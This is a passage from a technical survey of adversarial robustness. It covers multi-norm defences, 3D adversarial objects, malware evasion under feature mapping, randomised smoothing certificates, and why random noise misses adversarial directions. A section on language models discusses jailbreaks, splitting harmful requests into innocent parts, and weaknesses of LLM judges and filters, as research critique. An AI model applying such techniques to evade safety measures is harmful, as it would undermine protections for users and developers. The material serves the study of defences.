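Even 15.9% is low, because with ten equally common categories, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time, whatever the attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared 16 defended models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

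### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work adds detail to these findings without changing them much. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural-looking corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. A defender who can use only one kind of training would therefore do better to train on norm-bounded attacks.

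Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid the compromise by keeping several specialists inside one network. They train one model on L1 attacks and another on L∞ attacks, then join the two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, with a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

Each t between 0 and 1 gives a complete model, and training adjusts ω so that the models along the curve are robust to the union. Models near each end are most robust to perturbations in that end's norm, while L2 robustness peaks in between. Zhang and Wang turn a few of these models into experts that share most of their layers, and small routers assign each input to an expert.

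An adversary can also attack the routing by choosing a perturbation that steers an image to an expert that is weak against it. The method therefore leaves out any expert whose worst-case accuracy is poor. Its accuracy on the union of perturbation sets was higher than that of the strongest earlier method tested, by 2.37 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100.

Another family of defences cleans the image with a generative model before classifying it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests several against unseen L1 and L2 attacks. Under L1 attacks on CIFAR-100, the baseline, DiffPure, kept only 13.51% accuracy, and one version of the paper's new method kept 12.97%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews the main approaches, including training on several attacks, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles, and judges that all of them bring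 limited gains.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because papers can choose different radii for the norms in a union. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) pairs an L∞ radius of 4/255 with an L1 radius of 75, while Croce and Hein used an L1 radius of 255 with the same L∞ radius on ImageNet. Both use an L2 radius of 2. For a linear classifier, by the hull formula, robustness at the L∞ radius and the larger L1 radius already implies robustness at the L2 radius (√(255 × 4/255) = 2). With an L1 radius of 75, it implies L2 robustness only up to about 1.1, so the L2 attacks test robustness that the other two requirements don't guarantee.

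### Objects seen from many angles

So far the adversary has edited a finished image. Someone who prints a picture or makes an object doesn't control how a camera will see it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues handle this with "expectation over transformation" in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). If t stands for a viewing condition, such as an angle, a distance and a level of light, the problem becomes

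max over δ ∈ Δ of E over t of loss(θ, t(x + δ), y)

For a three-dimensional object, x is the texture on its surface and t includes the rendering that turns the object into a picture. At each step, the attacker renders the object under a random sample of conditions, averages the gradients, and adjusts the texture. The adversary chose the angle in the rotation attacks on photographs, but here the angle is random and one texture has to work for all angles.

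*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the best-known result, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels "rifle" from most angles.

A texture can have a high expected loss across views but fool the classifier in only a few of them. Suppose there are two categories, and one texture gives a loss of 20 in a tenth of views and 0.1 in the rest. Its expected loss is 2.09, but it fools the classifier in only a tenth of views. Another texture with a loss of 1.5 in every view has a lower expected loss but fools the classifier every time, because the correct label gets a probability of only 0.22. An attacker can avoid this problem by minimising the expected loss measured against the wrong label, because that loss is high in every view where the attack fails.

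Defining this set requires choosing a distribution of viewing conditions as well as a limit on the texture. An attack or defence computed for bright daylight may not work at dusk.

### Programs that must still run

A change to malware is allowed only if the program still does its job. A detector converts each program into a feature vector, which might record the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. A gradient search can find a nearby vector that the detector labels harmless, but the attacker then needs a program with that vector, and one may not exist.

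Pierazzi and colleagues analyse this "inverse feature-mapping problem" in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). It arises wherever the step from object to features has no inverse or no gradient, and they list attacks in several such domains, including PDF files, Windows programs, network traffic and text. For example, switching off the feature "sends text messages" would break an app that steals money by sending them. Switching on a feature that comes only with a particular software library means adding the library, which may switch on a dozen other features and produce a different vector from the one the search found.

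There may also be many ways to make the same change. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) gives the example of a detector that looks for short sequences in a file. An attacker can add a given sequence in several ways, some of which break the program. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also points out that the converted file may not run.

Attackers therefore search among changes that keep the program working. According to the survey, some use the gradient to choose among them, and others make random changes and keep those that bring the program closer to passing. In effect, they solve

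max over T of loss(θ, φ(T(z)), y)

where z is the program, T is a change that preserves its behaviour, and φ computes the features. Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack, which could add keywords but not remove them, was an early approximation of this set.

The mismatch isn't always serious. In preliminary experiments with one set of Android features, *PAD* (2023) found that unwanted side effects on other features didn't noticeably weaken the attack. The mismatch matters more for judging defences. A detector that resists every vector in a set also resists every real program in that set, so including impossible vectors lowers accuracy but not safety. However, a real attacker may add so much harmless code that the program ends up far outside any small ball around the original program's features.

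### Changing words without changing meaning

Text has the same problem as software, and it also lacks an agreed test of whether a change is acceptable. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may replace every word. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, much as pixel norms are a poor measure of how different a shifted photograph looks.

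The search is harder too, because words can't change in small steps as pixels can. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible substitutes for each has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness for language models without requiring a norm:

robustness(f) = 1 − sup over a ∈ 𝔄 of Risk(a, f)

Here 𝔄 is a family of attacks, Risk is the expected damage from attack a on model f, and "sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there is one. The formula has the same form as adversarial risk. The difficulty is in deciding which attacks belong in 𝔄 and what counts as damage.

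### Why language models make the problem harder to define

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that nobody can answer either question well for language models. They contrast the language-model problems with robustness to bounded image changes, a problem that researchers can state precisely but still haven't solved after a decade.

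Image attacks need a limited set of allowed perturbations, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label and so doesn't reveal a mistake by the classifier. Jailbreaks can use any text, including role play and long conversations, because developers want the model to refuse harmful requests however a user phrases them. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make the problem trivial for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be wrong. But defining a jailbreak as "any input that produces harmful text" is too broad, because it includes asking the model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied.

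The loss is also unclear, because "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas an image attack succeeds when the label is wrong. Attack programs often maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the answer opens by agreeing to help, but a model can agree and then write nothing useful. Even with a substitute, automatic search works badly on discrete text, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. This undermines the usual estimate of the worst case, which depends on automatic search finding attacks at least as strong as those a person would find.

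Robustness is also hard to test. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. A model that refuses everything looks safe, so testers also have to measure usefulness, which has no single test set. Companies update their models without notice, so an attack that worked last month may fail for reasons nobody outside the company can check.

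Other papers reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that language-model research has no agreed measure of how difficult an attack is, while image research uses norm limits for this. It adds that most studies look for jailbreaks that someone could find in reasonable time, not for the true worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that these tests mix two questions, what the model ought to do and whether an attacker can make it do otherwise. It recommends studying smaller problems with measurable goals alongside broader tests.

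### Replies

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position, including that the field has become messier because it is finally studying real security. Researchers could define a bounded problem for text, for example by allowing only a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of norm balls supports this objection, since they found no real attacker who had to stay inside one. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is valuable even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. They criticise work that claims scientific progress without defining a problem well enough to measure that progress.

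Jailbreaks may also be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because an image classifier has to label cats, and only cats, as "cat", while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. Some defences detect harmful content from a direction in the model's activations and block it. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is also hard to define which outputs the model must avoid. They add that detectors for adversarial images worked on similar principles and later attacks defeated them.

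A more practical reply is that companies can surround a model with filters and monitoring that make failure rare, so they don't need a model that never fails. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test a complicated, secret system.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful text under some attack. The disagreement is partly about whether the average or the worst case matters more. A lower average success rate is real protection if attackers are few and each attempt takes a lot of effort. But if attackers can keep trying and one success is enough to cause serious harm, the worst case matters more. No one yet has a reliable way to estimate the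 worst case for language models.

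## Why does random noise miss what a search finds?

A model can have a low average loss and a high worst-case loss at the same time. Mądry and Kolter explain this by calling adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack". Between standard risk, which leaves perturbations out, and adversarial risk, which counts only the worst ones, lies the average loss under random perturbations:

noise risk = E over (x, y) of [ E over random δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

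Suppose the loss around every image is 0.1, except in a billionth of the perturbation set, where it is 5. Standard risk is 0.1, and noise risk is only about 0.000000005 higher. Adversarial risk is 5. Someone who tried a million random perturbations of one image would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful one.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, and removing errors that carry so little weight in that average barely changes it. Mądry and colleagues conclude in their lecture notes that adversarial examples don't necessarily show that training has failed, because it wasn't set up to lower the worst-case loss. Training on images with added random noise has the same drawback, because it also lowers an average.

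This argument explains how harmful perturbations can survive training and go unnoticed in testing. It doesn't explain why they exist in the first place.

### Noise and computed changes on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues compared random and computed changes on MNIST. They measured size as the root mean square change per pixel, so a size of 0.1 equals an L2 size of 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. The second column of the table gives the average size of the computed changes that made each model mislabel every training image. The other columns give error rates on the same images.

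| Model | Computed changes, 100% error | No change | Noise of size 0.1 | Noise of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weakest penalty on weights | 0.062 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, strongest penalty on weights | 0.14 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |

Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each pixel. On the two networks with hidden layers, noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, while computed changes of about 0.06 caused errors on every image. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. The linear models show a similar gap, so the gap isn't unique to deep networks.

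### How much larger must the noise be?

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, if the decision boundary is flat enough, random noise typically has to be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful perturbation before it changes the classifier's output, where d is the number of input dimensions.

The reason is easiest to see with a flat boundary at distance r from the input, where the shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary. A random direction can be written as a vector v of length 1. The squares of its d components add up to 1, and no direction is favoured, so the component along the shortest route is typically about 1/√d. Each unit of movement along v therefore brings the input only about 1/√d closer to the boundary, and the input has to travel about r√d to reach it. That is about 55 times the shortest distance for a CIFAR-10 image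 and 388 times for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an adversary with a limited choice, who gets m random directions and may combine them in any way. The part of the shortest route that lies within this m-dimensional subspace has a length of about √(m/d), so the smallest harmful perturbation in the subspace has a size of about

r √(d/m)

Searching over even a few random directions therefore removes much of the protection. With 10 random directions, the factor for the large photograph falls from 388 to about 123. When the number of directions is 1% of the number of dimensions, the factor is 10 for an image of any size.

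Networks have curved boundaries, so the theorem needs a limit on curvature. At each point on the boundary between two labels, imagine the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays entirely on one side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius, over all points and both sides. The condition is

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and on how certain the result has to be, and is close to 1 when m is large. When the condition holds, the smallest harmful perturbation in the subspace is between about 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(d/m), give or take factors that are also close to 1 for large m.

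For a two-class boundary, a 224-pixel photograph and m equal to 1% of d, this condition requires every ball to have a radius at least 550 times r for the guarantee to hold with 80% probability. The condition gets stricter as m shrinks, so it is hardest to meet for purely random noise, where m is 1.

Fawzi and colleagues couldn't measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they tested the prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For values of m from d/4 down to d/100, the average ratio between the two perturbation sizes was within 10% of √(d/m). Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where the regions of three labels met. This is good evidence for the formula in that range, but the averages don't include a single random direction.

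The researchers also tried allowing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at various positions and sizes. This left d/228 dimensions, so the formula predicts that the smallest harmful change would be about 15 times as large as it is without the restriction. They found a combination too faint to see that made a network label the photograph "pineapple".

### How much of the ball is harmful?

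We can also ask what share of an L2 ball lies beyond a flat boundary. Let the ball have radius 1 and the boundary be 0.1 from its centre. A slice through the ball at a distance t from the centre is itself a ball, with one dimension fewer and a radius of √(1 − t²). Its volume is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2), so the harmful share is

∫ from 0.1 to 1 of (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) dt ÷ ∫ from −1 to 1 of (1 − t²)^((d−1)/2) dt

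In three dimensions, the slice at t = 0.1 has 99% of the area of the central slice. In 3,072 dimensions, it has only 0.00002% of the central slice's volume, because a slice's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power 3,071. Nearly all of the ball's volume therefore lies very close to the central slice.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove an upper bound on this share. For a boundary at a tenth of the radius, the bound is ½ × 0.99^(d/2).

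| Input | d | Share beyond the boundary | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in ordinary space | 3 | 43% | 49% |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.25% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.4 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 224-pixel photograph | 150,528 | below 10⁻³³⁰ | below 10⁻³²⁸ |

For a CIFAR-10 photograph, we would have to draw more than 70 million random perturbations to expect one to be harmful. For the larger photograph, no practical number of draws would be enough. Yet the decision boundary is equally close in all four cases, and for a linear classifier a single gradient gives the direction to it.

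The gap is just as wide for L∞ perturbations. For the linear score with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the worst perturbation within a radius of 8/255 moves the score by 0.96. If we toss a coin for the sign of each change instead, the score typically moves by only

0.01 × 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.017

This is smaller by a factor of √3072, or 55. An image with a score of 0.9 would cross the boundary only if at least 2,971 of the 3,072 coin tosses came out right, which has a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰.

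### Sampling as a test

Sutton and colleagues tested how often random sampling finds a weakness that is known to exist. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, and also used two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each image, they looked for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the network's label. If they found one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from L2 balls with radii of two, five and ten times its size. The noise columns in the table give the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label.

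| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Noise, 2 times | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Random noise twice as large as the attack almost never changed the label. Even where noise ten times as large did, few of the draws had that effect. In two examples from Sutton and colleagues, the label changed in 4.15% of the 2,000 draws for a cat and 0.2% for an aeroplane.

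At the largest noise size, random draws succeeded on 40.6% of CIFAR-10 images, still far more than a flat boundary at the distance the attack found would allow. Only 1.4 in 100 million draws would cross such a boundary, so 2,000 draws per image should succeed on about 0.003% of images. The attack probably overestimated the distance because it moved along one straight line and never recomputed the gradient. If the boundary were 60% as far away, about one draw in 2,000 would cross it. Curved boundaries could also explain part of the gap.

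### Why a margin hides the weakness

Sutton and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap almost completely. The classifier's boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all the points in each ball lie within 0.03 of the slice through its centre parallel to the boundary, and so between 0.02 and 0.08 from the boundary. The classifier is almost always right, but a perturbation of size 0.08 can fool it on almost every point. A random perturbation from a ball of radius 0.5 moves a point to the wrong side only about four times in a million.

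The small gap between typical points and the boundary is essential because it lets a classifier pass ordinary tests with noise without stopping an attacker. In a second model, each class fills half a ball, and the two flat faces touch. Most points then lie extremely close to the boundary, and random perturbations from a ball of radius 1 change the label about a quarter of the time, however many dimensions there are. A classifier like that would fail the noise tests.

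### Does training on noise help?

Sutton and colleagues also added random noise to the training images for their CIFAR-10 networks. The noise barely changed the share of images on which the attack could fool the networks, and the strongest noise lowered accuracy considerably.

Training on Gaussian noise worked better in other studies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found that it moved the boundary further from typical images, though adversarial training moved it more. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Restricting perturbations to those that produced other valid images of the task cut adversarial errors by about 90%, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

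The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any perturbation with an L2 size of up to 5, ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, changed its label. Noise training could double the distance to the decision boundary for many images without changing that count. The experiments also used different networks and tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement.

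### What errors under noise reveal

Ford and colleagues don't dispute that sampling misses small harmful perturbations. Their point is that errors under much larger noise already reveal how close the boundary is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each value, and μ the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong. For a flat boundary, the distance from the original image is exactly

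r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33.

The formula holds because the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every direction, including the direction of the shortest route to the boundary. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, which is a distance of 0.23 when σ = 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with this σ has a typical L2 size of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

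Making errors rarer increases the distance to the boundary surprisingly little. If the error rate at the same σ fell from 1% to one in 100 million, the distance would grow only from 0.23 to 0.56. To move a flat boundary further away, a defender needs an error rate of practically zero under large noise. That is hard to achieve. After training on noise with σ = 0.15, Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

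The formula also reconciles these results with those of Sutton and colleagues, who tested noise only up to ten times the size of their attack. In 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as large as the distance to a flat boundary almost never crosses it, but noise 24 times as large crosses it 1% of the time, and noise 55 times as large 16% of the time. Sampling can detect a nearby boundary if the noise is large enough, but working out how near it is requires assuming that the boundary is roughly flat.

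Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary assumption on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image were labelled "miniature poodle", which implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so a distance estimated from the error rate for one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

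### Noisy images and clean ones

If a classifier's error rate μ on noisy copies of an image is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far a set of given probability can be from typical points. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender, because it keeps errors as far from the noisy copies as possible.

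The theorem doesn't cover the original image. Imagine a classifier that is wrong only at points more than 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, it would also mislabel about 1% of the noisy copies, since nearly all of them lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original. The noisy copies would be close to errors, but the original would be 5.7 from the nearest one, not 0.23. Experiments with PGD indicate that trained networks mostly don't behave like this.

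The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It became more robust to small perturbations but no more accurate under noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

The link also provides a quick check on proposed defences. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy under Gaussian noise for several ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that stronger attacks had already broken. None did better under noise than an undefended network. If a defence had really increased the distance to the boundary, accuracy under noise would normally have improved, so this test could have exposed the failures without any attack.

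### Turning noise into a certificate

Randomised smoothing makes the link between noise and distance a guarantee by changing the classifier. The new classifier g labels an image by adding Gaussian noise many times, running the original classifier f on each noisy copy, and returning the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how robust g is. If f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 size below

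R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change g's answer. With two labels, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two labels considers every classifier that gives the right label with probability p_A and asks which of them a perturbation δ harms most. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the perturbation lowers the probability of the right label to

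Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The right label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f is right on 99% of noisy copies and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

This is the same formula Ford and colleagues used, with p_A = 1 − μ. It gives the original classifier f's distance to the boundary only if the boundary is flat, but it gives a safe radius for the smoothed classifier g whatever the boundary looks like. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because f might have a flat boundary.

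In practice, p_A has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

They trained the original classifier on noisy images, because it has to label such images and ordinary training doesn't include them. The table gives their results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius.

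| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

In 2019, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

These radii are small compared with the usual L∞ limit. Changing every value in a 224×224 colour photograph by one brightness level has an L2 size of 388/255, or about 1.5, which a certificate of radius 0.5 doesn't cover. Gaussian noise gives certificates only for L2 balls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses other kinds of noise to certify other shapes, along with negative results about the method's limits.

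Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise, including randomised smoothing, need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. The objection applies to sampling near an image to find out whether f has a harmful perturbation there. It is weaker against smoothing, which doesn't need to find such a perturbation. The number of samples smoothing needs to certify a radius of a given multiple of σ, at a given confidence, is the same in any dimension.

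High dimensions still cause a problem because the total noise is large. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224×224-pixel photograph has a typical L2 size of 194, compared with a certified radius of 1 or 2. The original classifier has to recognise photographs through this noise, and accuracy falls as σ increases. Cohen and colleagues argue, however, that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel before becoming unrecognisable, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

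### Estimating rare failures

Sometimes we want to know the probability of failure under random perturbations, for example when the danger is a noisy sensor and not an attacker. Plain sampling needs many samples when failures are rare. If none of n random perturbations causes an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n. To estimate a probability of 1.4 in 100 million to within about 10%, we would need roughly 7 billion samples.

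Webb and others proposed a method in 2019 that needs less computation. It uses multilevel splitting to break one rare event into a series of more common ones, based on the margin between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong label and the correct label.

1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and keep the 100 with the largest margins. The smallest margin among them becomes the first threshold.
2. Build a new set of 1,000 by copying the survivors and moving each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes it below the threshold. The moves have to follow the original noise distribution.
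3. Keep the top 100 again, raise the threshold, and repeat until the margin needed for an error is within reach.
4. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If seven rounds each keep a tenth of the perturbations, and 14% of the last set cause errors, the estimated probability of an error is 0.1⁷ × 0.14, or 1.4 in 100 million. This takes eight sets of 1,000 perturbations, plus the random moves between them.

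The method succeeds where plain sampling fails because, like an attack, it uses the scores to move towards errors. It can also fail like an attack if the surviving samples cluster in one high-margin region and miss a separate harmful one. Cohen and colleagues decided against using it for their certificates because it appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

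## Are adversarial examples isolated points or large regions?

A set of adversarial examples can be small, close to the original image, surrounded by non-adversarial inputs, or hard to find. A flat decision boundary shows that it can have some of these properties without the others. The earlier volume calculation for a CIFAR-10 image used an L2 ball of radius 1 and a flat boundary 0.1 from its centre, and only 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ of the ball's volume lay beyond the boundary.

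That harmful part is tiny and close to the image, but it is one connected region, because a straight line between any two harmful points passes only through harmful points. It is also wide. Where the boundary cuts the ball, the cross-section has a radius of √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995, so an adversary who has just crossed the boundary can move almost a full unit in any direction parallel to it and still fool the classifier. The region is easy to find too, because a single gradient gives the direction to it.

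How easy it is to find adversarial examples depends on the search method as well as on the region that contains them. Gradient masking can keep a gradient-based search from finding even a large region of adversarial examples.

### Pockets like the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested, only as a possible explanation, that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets". These examples would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image.

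Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the analogy with a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It classifies every irrational number correctly and every rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) incorrectly. A number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. But every number has rational numbers, which the classifier gets wrong, as close to it as we like.

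| | Flat boundary | Rational-number classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of nearby inputs | 1.4 in 100 million | zero |
| Distance to the nearest error | 0.1 | as small as we like |
| After a tiny random change to an error | usually still wrong | right again |
| Does a gradient lead to the error? | yes | no |

Taken literally, the analogy can't describe a neural network. A network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if a wrong label has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point. The balls could still be tiny. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input, and got upper bounds between 2.75 and 11. Multiplying the bounds for all eight layers gives about 790,000. Under these bounds, a wrong label that leads by one unit of score could lose its lead after the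 input changes by about a millionth. But these are upper bounds, so they don't show that balls this small exist.

Tanay and Griffin mainly object that nothing explains why training would create pockets. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, agree, and add that networks give confident labels to images of pure noise, which are common in the space of possible images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested an ordinary MNIST network on 10,000 random noise images, and it assigned a probability above 50% to some digit on 98.35% of them.

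Szegedy and colleagues' own experiments are also evidence against small pockets. They computed the smallest perturbations they could find for one MNIST network, then lengthened each without changing its direction. If the errors lay in small pockets, the longer perturbations should often have overshot them. The table shows error rates on the attacked network and two others. Perturbation sizes are root mean square changes per pixel.

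| Perturbation | Network attacked | Different design, same training images | Same design, different training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest found, 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, lengthened to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Every lengthened perturbation still fooled the original network, and far more of them fooled the others.

### Small changes that add up

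Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They showed that changing each of a linear score's n inputs by at most ε can change the score by up to εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Small changes to the inputs therefore add up to a larger change in the score as n grows.

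On this account, adversarial directions form broad regions. If the decision boundary is flat and the shortest path to it has length r, a perturbation at an angle φ to that path crosses the boundary once its length exceeds r/cos φ. An adversary who can move by 2r can therefore use any direction less than 60° from the best one. The perturbation only has to point partly along the gradient and be long enough.

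Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples occupy large regions rather than isolated points. They tracked a network's scores for an image of a handwritten 4 while increasing ε in the FGSM direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They also averaged the outputs of twelve separately trained networks, which should have removed errors peculiar to any one of them. Perturbations computed against a single network still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations computed against the whole group.

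If deep networks behave much like linear classifiers, the two should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbations for a deep network and tried them on two simpler models: a linear classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When the deep network and the simpler model were both wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

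### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Linearity and many dimensions are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear support vector machine that isn't vulnerable, using 5,000 images from each of two classes. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly.

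The shortest route to the boundary turns the whole right half grey, changing 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each. The result looks halfway between the classes to a person too, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. Small changes to many pixels do add up here, but the difference between the classes also adds up over those same pixels.

Tanay and Griffin also question whether more dimensions make a classifier more vulnerable. A perturbation's effect on the score grows with the number of dimensions, but so does the original score if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test images took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about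 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

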